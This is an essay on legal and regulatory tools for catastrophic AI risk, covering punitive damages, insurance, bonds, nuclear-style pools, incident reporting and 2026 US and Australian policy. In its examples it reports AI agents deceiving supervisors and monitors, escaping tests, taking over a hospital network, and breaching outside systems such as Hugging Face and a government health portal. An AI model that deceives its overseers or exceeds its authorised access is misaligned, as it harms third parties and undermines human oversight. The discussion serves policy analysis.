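Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm that they can pay for. The victims would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

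Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The same flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller harm, such as an agent that deceives its supervisors and costs a customer $10 million. The court can impose the extra award only if the smaller harm occurs, so it has to divide by the chance of that:

added award = expected uninsurable loss ÷ chance of the smaller harm

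The punitive damages are therefore $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion. The developer has a 1 per cent chance of paying them, so their expected cost is $100 million, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe. A precaution that halved both the chance of paying and the chance of catastrophe would save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages.

Weil's example is an AI system that recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving them. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He divides the expected loss of $2 billion among the participants, so each receives another $20 million in punitive damages. But $2 billion is enough only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If that harm had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to total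 $20 billion.

The developer must also be able to pay the award. If the chance of the smaller harm in the first example were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would be $100 billion, twice what the developer owns. For this developer and this risk, the method works fully only if that chance is at least 0.2 per cent. Weil concedes in a post for LawAI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller harms as warnings.

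**Estimating the risk.** In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he expects each side to call experts and the jury to estimate the risk the developer should have seen when it released the system. The failure would be evidence of that risk, although jurors should not read too much into it. He argues that juries can be imprecise as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Any safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, he says, and a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

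Errors in estimating very small chances may not cancel out, however. Suppose a case is equally likely to go to any of three juries, which would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent and award $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion respectively. If the middle jury is right, the other two are each off by a factor of ten, yet the average award is $37 billion. Even if the developer could pay only $50 billion of the largest award, it would expect to pay about $20 billion, twice the correct amount.

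In the post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks these researchers to help calculate the damages. Better methods might narrow the range of estimates. A regulator also needs an estimate, but often a rougher one is enough. To justify a $20 million containment measure, it only has to show that the measure prevents more than $20 million of expected loss.

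American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. For a $10 million loss, that suggests a maximum of about $90 million, while Weil's method gives $10 billion. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. An award for endangering the whole public comes close to such punishment.

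Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But states would still be bound by the Constitution. A statute that set out the formula in advance would help, because the Supreme Court is partly concerned that companies have fair warning of a penalty. Even so, it would be risky to base a whole policy on an award of 1,000 times the compensation.

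A developer facing a $10 billion punitive award might prevent the smaller harm that warns of a larger risk without reducing the larger risk. Suppose its agents tend to deceive customers, and a $5 million filter stops them only in situations where someone has noticed the deception. The filter saves the developer $100 million in expected punitive damages, but the underlying tendency remains, and the public faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe.

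Weil would make the award depend on how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. Harm from an agent that deceived its monitors would lead to a large award, and harm from billing errors to a small one or none. This gives developers a reason to focus on the right kind of failure, but they would still have a reason to use the filter. If it works, the smaller harm never happens and no court examines the flaw. Weil accepts that such cheap measures could defeat his proposal, though he sees no strong reason to expect them. If they did defeat it, he would consider other policies.

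Developers could also settle the warning cases privately. Victims would demand a sum based on the likely award, so developers would still pay for the risk, but regulators and other companies would learn less about the failure.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, and the required coverage would increase with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Insurers would charge for the risk before anything went wrong. A developer could not release a model unless it could persuade an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or its investors to put up enough capital instead.

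Suppose the $50 billion developer had to insure the whole $500 billion loss, and the chance of the loss was 0.2 per cent a year. The insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. If the $200 million precaution halved the chance, the premium could fall to $500 million, and the developer would buy the precaution to get the lower premium.

This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes the precaution. The developer would then have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the disaster and the developer would keep its $50 billion. Shavell warns of this problem with compulsory insurance. The insurer can restore some of the incentive by making the developer pay the first part of any loss.

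Insurers have sometimes become good inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it insured, and boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn which faults mattered. Frontier AI has no comparable record of large losses. An insurer would need incident reports, test results and permission to run its own tests, and it would have to reassess the premium whenever the model changed substantially. Developers may not want to reveal that much.

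An insurer also has to know whether many claims could arrive at once. A house fire usually leaves most other insured houses undamaged, so insuring more houses makes the insurer's losses more predictable. But a flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, so selling more policies to users of that model would only increase the insurer's loss.

In 2024 Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually covered at most about $10 billion. If the developer added a policy of that size to its $50 billion in assets, the precaution would be worth $60 million to the developer and its insurer together, still far below its value to society. Weil would start by assuming that little is insurable and let developers prove otherwise. If a developer obtained a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover losses up to that amount, and his punitive damages would apply only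 to the risk above it.

Insurance for AI itself has been much more limited. The press reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but the figure was disputed. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies by using standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. A business that relies on its ordinary policy may therefore have no cover for this harm.

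Some insurers do sell specialised AI policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. An insurer can use test results to price the risk that, for example, a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95 to 85 per cent. Such a policy helps a business with a faulty chatbot, but it does not compensate the victims of a cyberattack by an escaped AI agent.

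A bond requires the developer to set money aside before it releases a model. A $5 billion bond would stop the developer from paying that money to shareholders or moving it to another company. It would not make the $50 billion developer more careful, because the developer already had that $5 billion to lose. It would have more effect on a subsidiary with $1 billion, which would have to raise and risk another $4 billion. The bond costs the developer the extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If the money earned 4 per cent in government bonds instead of 10 per cent in the business, a $5 billion bond would cost $300 million a year.

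American coal companies have to post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine, but some states accepted a company's own promise as the bond. When three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. A bond for AI developers would need to be cash or another company's guarantee.

### What nuclear power did

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as a possible model for AI. Congress passed the act in 1957, when insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance. In 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. The act covers the cost of an accident at a large power reactor in layers.

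| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the second layer totals roughly $15 billion. Each owner pays at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount. In return for taking part, the industry is not liable for anything above the two layers. After the most serious accidents, operators lose most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

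The arrangement has never faced a very large accident. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, well within the first layer. Japan, which had no large pool, made nuclear operators liable without limit but required TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, to hold only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation after the 2011 disaster exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the state had to finance it.

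A pool also gives companies a reason to watch one another, since each may have to pay for another's accident. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its plants, and an insurer owned by the industry has used the results when setting premiums. Many electricity companies serve separate regions and can share safety information without losing customers, but frontier developers compete directly and would be more reluctant to show rivals how their models work.

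There are also too few frontier developers to raise much money through a shared pool. If the 12 developers in Epoch AI's count formed one, each would have to pledge $1.25 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer of liability coverage. A $500 billion pool would require about $42 billion from each, which most could not pay.

Weil objects mainly to the limit on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI model, so developers or their insurers need to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In the example, limiting liability to the nuclear total of about $15.5 billion would reduce the value of the precaution to $15.5 million for all companies and insurers together. That is less than the $50 million it was worth to the developer alone with no pool and no limit. The Price-Anderson model could still get money to victims of a medium-sized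 disaster faster than years of litigation would.

A government could keep the pool and charge developers for cover above it. If it agreed to cover losses between $60 billion and $500 billion, and the chance of the full loss was 0.2 per cent a year, a fair annual premium would be $880 million. Halving the chance would save the developer $440 million, which is more than the $200 million precaution costs. But the government would have to estimate the same small probabilities as Weil's juries. It would also be under pressure to set the premium too low, because taxpayers would not see the cost until a disaster happened.

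Nuclear accidents also happen at a known site, run by a licensed operator with assets in the same country. An AI agent can harm people in many countries at once, and the developer may have no assets in any of them. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible.

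## Combining thresholds, fines and liability

Governments usually use more than one instrument to control a dangerous product. American drug makers must test a medicine before they sell it, and patients it injures can still sue. A legislature can treat frontier AI the same way, but it must decide how much to rely on each instrument. Shavell compared regulation and liability on four conditions, and for frontier AI some of them favor regulation while others favor liability.

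### Shavell's four conditions

Liability has the advantage when companies understand a risk better than the authority does, because it leaves them to choose their own precautions. Frontier developers usually know their models better than any official, though OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim. An authority that receives reports from every developer may also recognise a weakness shared by five laboratories that have each had one escape, which each laboratory might treat as a fluke. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a required minimum level of precaution can correct for companies that underestimate this kind of risk.

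Regulation has the advantage over liability when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, like the $50 billion developer facing a $500 billion loss. It also does better when victims are unlikely to sue, which may be because they don't know an AI model was involved or because each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Delay also weakens the threat of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a final judgment can come years or decades after a claim, and that most claims settle before a court can clarify the law.

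Liability usually costs less to administer than supervision, but the difference is smaller when there are few companies to supervise. Supervising 12 frontier developers at $5 million each would cost $60 million a year. If this cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point, it would save an expected $100 million a year. Supervising 10,000 companies that use the models, at $100,000 each, would cost $1 billion a year for what might be a similar benefit. A compute or spending threshold keeps the number of companies small enough for supervision to be worthwhile.

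### Why two instruments can beat one

A regulator that cannot tell which companies are the most dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it has little effect on a company that cannot pay damages. In Shavell's 1983 model, the standard and liability can each make up for the other's weakness.

Suppose that a company spending $10 million on safety has a 2 per cent chance of an accident, and that each doubling of its spending halves that chance. A subsidiary has $20 million in assets and a parent that the courts cannot reach, and an accident at the subsidiary would cost $500 million. An accident at a large laboratory would cost $24.5 billion, which the laboratory could pay in full. Society does best if the subsidiary spends $10 million on safety and the laboratory spends $70 million.

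| Rule | Subsidiary spends | Laboratory spends | Safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $2 million | $70 million | $192 million |
| One standard for both, no liability | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Liability and a lower standard | $10 million | $70 million | $160 million |

With liability in place, the regulator can lower its standard from $50 million to $10 million, because the laboratory will spend more than the minimum anyway. Shavell assumed that all companies have the same assets, but he reached the same general conclusion. He identified two exceptions. Liability adds nothing to regulation if companies own very little or victims almost never sue, and regulation is unnecessary if victims always sue and companies can always pay.

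Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine regulation with liability, which applies even when every victim sues and every company can pay. Under a negligence rule, a developer has to guess how much care a court will later require. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in a working paper with the same title, showed that companies take too little care when they are very uncertain about this, and can take too much when they are slightly uncertain.

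In the example below, the standard programme is best for society. The law is so vague that the developer sees a 50 per cent chance of losing in court after an accident with the basic programme, 45 per cent with the standard one and 44 per cent with the extended one. The developer's own cost is the price of the programme plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Programme | Price | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost, vague law | Developer's cost, basic programme required |
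|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million | $60 million | $110 million |
| Standard | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million | $62.5 million | $85 million |
| Extended | $45 million | $48 million | $93 million | $66 million | $87 million |

Without regulation, the developer chooses the basic programme. If a regulator makes that programme the legal minimum, the developer concludes that a court will demand more. It expects to lose every case if it does only the basic programme, and its chances of losing with the other two rise to 90 and 88 per cent. It therefore chooses the standard programme, although the regulator required less.

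This works only if developers believe courts will treat the minimum as a floor. If they expect a court to accept compliance as sufficient, they will stop at the basic programme. A minimum also does not help when the law is fairly clear and companies are already too cautious. If the chance of losing were 20 per cent with the standard programme and 2 per cent with the extended one, the developer would choose the extended programme even without regulation.

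### Four kinds of harm

The right combination depends on the harm. Suppose a country has a compute threshold, and developers above it must test, contain and monitor their models from the start of training and report escapes within 72 hours. The authority can order changes and fine a breach up to 3 per cent of turnover, and victims can sue for negligence. The table applies this regime to four events:

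- In the near miss, an agent escapes from a test and gains control of a hospital's network, but stops before it harms any patients. Repairs cost $1 million.
- The outage is the earlier one, in which an agent stops card payments for two days and causes $2 billion of losses.
- In the fraud, criminals use a model to steal $50 from each of four million people.
- The catastrophe costs $500 billion, and the developer is worth $50 billion.

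| Event | Threshold with duties | Fines | Liability | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Containment duty applies before the test; a report follows within days and an order within weeks | For poor containment, probably a year or more later | The hospital may recover its repair costs | Escapes that nobody notices |
| Outage | Testing duty applies before release | For the missing test, probably a year or more later | Contract claims; most negligence claims fail | Most lost profits, and mistakes by the deployer and operator |
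| Fraud | Monitoring may catch it within days, if the model is above the threshold | The authority can add up all the losses | Each loss is too small for a lawsuit, and a group claim is uncertain | Criminals who use smaller or downloaded models |
| Catastrophe | Tests and orders can prevent it | Useful only for a breach found beforehand | At most $50 billion, after years | At least $450 billion of losses |

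After the near miss, a $1 million claim would give a large developer almost no reason to change. The pressure to change would come mainly from the duties, but only if they apply to models in testing, which California's do not. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's finding that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

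The outage also depends on companies below any compute threshold. The operator switched off human approval, and no rule for frontier developers would have prevented that. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. A payments regulator could, for instance, require a person to approve any deletion on a critical system. The legislature would have to change the rule on purely financial losses for the shops to recover their lost profits.

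Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $50. A group claim for the full $200 million would be worth bringing, but the developer would argue that the losses are purely financial and that criminals caused them. A public authority could still fine the developer for failing to monitor misuse, though the victims might receive none of the money. A quick order to close the criminals' accounts may help more people than a fine several years later.

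Victims of the catastrophe would recover at most 10% of their losses, so the country has to rely on measures taken beforehand, including fines for failing to take precautions.

### How the instruments affect one another

Requiring a developer to keep records can help the people it injures. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues find in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability. They propose more thorough safety documentation, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields. If the developer in the outage had to record which tests it ran, a victim could show that a test was missing without reconstructing how the model was developed.

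The authority and the courts can also punish the same failure twice. Suppose a failure causes $100 million of harm, victims have a 40 per cent chance of recovering it all, and the authority has a 50 per cent chance of imposing a fine. The developer expects to pay $40 million in damages. A fine of $120 million would add an expected $60 million, making the total equal to the harm. An authority that ignored the damages would set the fine at $200 million, and the developer would expect to pay $140 million in total. The statute could avoid this by requiring the authority to account for damages when it bases a fine on harm. A fine for lying needs no such adjustment, because it punishes the lie rather than the harm.

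Regulation can also protect a developer from lawsuits if the law treats compliance as a defence. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of a wrong verdict can discourage useful activity. They conclude that compliance with a safety standard should rule out liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others.

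For example, a developer that meets every requirement could earn $8 million from a model that would bring other people $20 million in benefits. It expects mistaken verdicts to cost it $10 million, so it does not release the model. A full compliance defence would remove that cost, and a partial defence that halved damages would reduce it to $5 million. The developer would release the model under either defence.

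But a full defence removes the reason to do more than the rules require. If an extra precaution costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, a developer with a full defence saves nothing by taking it. If the defence only halves damages, the developer takes the precaution because it saves $3 million in expected damages. A partial defence therefore works better in this example, though it would give too little incentive if the precaution cost $4 million. A full defence makes more sense where the standard is demanding and the regulator keeps it up to date, but those conditions are hard to assume for frontier AI.

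### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets a stated standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary one for AI developers. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers, and certification would protect them from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

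This would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny without legally requiring them to, and specialist certifiers might update their standards faster than a legislature could. It would also reduce a risk that developers find hard to control. But in the fraud example, a certified developer might owe the four million victims nothing, even if a jury would have found its monitoring careless. Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would need to inspect their work and close the bad ones.

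California's SB 813 began as a similar bargain, as LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, a later draft would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and more advanced standards.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits both the protection and the commission. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire these auditors, who may charge market rates but may not tie their fees to an audit's result. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

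An audit therefore gives a developer evidence that it took care, but a victim can still argue that the developer did not do enough, so the incentive to pay for an audit is weak. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of facing a $100 million case, and an audit lowers its chance of losing that case from 50 to 45 per cent, the audit reduces expected damages by $500,000. That may be less than the audit costs.

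SB 813 may matter more as preparation for mandatory audits. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. If California later requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, it will already have rules on who may perform them.

### Getting developers to report incidents

If reporting an incident helps victims sue, the developer has a reason not to report it. Suppose an escaped agent causes $30 million of damage. If the developer reports the escape, the victims learn who was responsible and recover the full amount. If it stays silent, they have only a 20 per cent chance of finding out, so its expected damages are $6 million. If the authority also has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the failure to report, the fine for that failure must exceed $120 million for reporting to be cheaper.

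Developers can more easily justify not reporting an incident when the duty to report is unclear. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the EU's reporting duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has also not said whether it told the AI Office about its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and it recommends a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

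Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and to define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Read literally, it would exclude an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

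Legislatures can also protect developers that report. Developers promised immunity from fines would still fear lawsuits. Banning lawsuits would remove that fear but deprive victims of a way to seek compensation. As a compromise, a statute could bar victims from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. Even then, victims might learn from the report whom to sue.

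As with pilots' reports, protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because there is little or no damage to compensate. If an incident has injured someone, a large penalty for failing to report it seems fairer than taking away the victim's claim. Developers should also lose protection if they report late, lie or acted deliberately, since they could otherwise easily excuse misconduct by reporting it.

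### Which instrument should come first

One argument for starting with transparency is that nobody yet knows which precautions work best. A legislature that writes detailed requirements now may entrench poor ones, while published frameworks and incident reports provide evidence for writing better rules later. A mistake in a disclosure rule mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. The three state laws that AEI surveyed take this approach, and it has had some effect, as the Midas Project's challenge to OpenAI showed. But disclosure depends on what developers notice and choose to promise, and it does not compensate victims.

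Weil would put liability first. He argues that developers who expected to pay for harm would probably follow any rule whose benefits clearly exceed its costs, even without regulation. He thinks regulators will set some of the other rules too strictly and some too loosely, so he expects regulation to hold back innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk. He accepts that some harms, such as political disinformation, do not lead to claims for damages, and that even a laboratory facing liability may be unable to keep out a foreign state's hackers. He would add security rules and direct government help to protect against such hacking. His argument is strongest for concentrated harm that a developer can afford to pay for, which describes only part of the outage and very little of the fraud.

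Supporters of binding rules answer that an order can stop a dangerous model before anyone is hurt, regardless of its developer's assets. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government set safety standards, examine developers itself, and issue penalties and emergency orders that courts could promptly review. Accredited private verifiers would later take over some of the checking. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk, so developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. Developers would also file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research.

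This plan needs officials who can recognise a dangerous model, and a mistaken order would be expensive. But the US government already intervenes without such a system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). An executive order that month called for developers to give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework for these reviews secret. De Mooy accepts the case for security reviews but wants published thresholds and deadlines.

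In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose replacing such improvised measures with a new expert agency. It would also regulate competition and data protection, because frontier developers depend on cloud services and data from markets that Congress has left largely unregulated. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but are far from complete. An agency with such broad powers would take longer to create than one that supervised only a dozen developers.

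### One federal rule or many state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. The case for it is that a frontier model is available in every state, so one state with strict rules can in effect regulate the whole country. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would also cost developers money without a proportionate gain in safety. And the federal government knows more about foreign hackers and biological weapons than a state attorney general does.

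The savings depend on how much the state laws differ. New York has aligned its RAISE Act with California's law, so a developer can already reuse much of its work. The states have also acted while Congress has not, and a federal law that replaced theirs with weaker duties would leave the public less protected.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow pre-emption of state law only in return for a strong federal system, and only for the task Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. It would give developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in their favour for complying. A federal testing rule could therefore replace a state's testing rule without blocking an injured person's lawsuit.

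The wording of a federal preemption clause would matter a great deal. If Congress displaced every state law "relating to" frontier AI, a developer could argue that this included negligence and public nuisance, the basis of one of California's claims against OpenAI. If courts agreed, victims would lose their claims unless Congress created a federal right to sue. A clause that kept state tort law but set one national standard for reports and audits would avoid most of the duplicated paperwork with much less harm to victims.

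### Congress and the White House accord

By late November 2026 Congress had passed none of the bipartisan bills on audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and emergency shutdowns, according to a summary of a blog post by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These bills include the kill-switch and liability bills and three others that would give the government or outside auditors more information.

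- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which began as a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident.
- The FRONTIER Act would increase the duties with the developer's size.

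The FRONTIER Act would set three levels of requirements, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model. A large developer would also hire an outside auditor to certify that it followed its own safety framework. For a very large developer, a licensed verifier would judge whether its safety practices were good enough. Under the state laws, a company can comply by keeping to a vague promise. The verifier's review would address this weakness for very large developers but leave it in place for large ones.

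OpenAI proposed a lighter federal regime in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluations but not let them block a model's release. It would instead rely on liability, without a general safe harbour. The evaluations would give victims useful evidence, but an evaluator who discovered a danger of the fourth kind in the table could not stop the release, and the developer could not pay for the resulting harm.

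For now, the main federal measures on frontier safety are voluntary. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely told the public it was following the accord might still face a deception claim, like the one California has brought over OpenAI's statements about its testing.

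### Australia's unfinished plan

Australia, which is designing its regime almost from scratch, announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties: secure models throughout their development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, and adapt to updated standards. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not given a figure, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered.

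The government also released the recommendations of a review into OpenAI's agents breaching its health portal. It called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate and accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to explore "limited use" protection, which would restrict how the authorities could use a developer's report against it. A parliamentary committee had recommended this protection in October, but the announcement of the six duties did not mention it.

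The table suggests answers to the main open questions, with the drawback of each.

| Open question | Possible answer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Those that train a model above 10^25 FLOP or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Misses small companies with very efficient models |
| When do the duties begin? | At the start of training, so that they cover internal tests | The regulator receives many reports of harmless events |
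| What must they report, and when? | Any loss of control or unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, within 72 hours of discovery | Early reports will be incomplete |
| How large are the penalties? | A share of worldwide turnover with a minimum sum, and more for concealment | Hard to collect from a company with no assets in Australia |
| What protection do reports receive? | No fine for promptly and honestly reporting an accidental near miss | Developers may still fear lawsuits |

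The reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor agents. The regulator would also need skilled evaluators, whom the Australian AI Safety Institute could supply, and a secure place for them to work.

None of the six duties provides compensation, so an Australian business that lost money to an escaped agent would have to rely on existing law unless the legislation added a right to claim. The plan applies to companies that wish to operate in Australia, so, like the EU's rules, it would be difficult to apply to a developer that sells nothing in its market.
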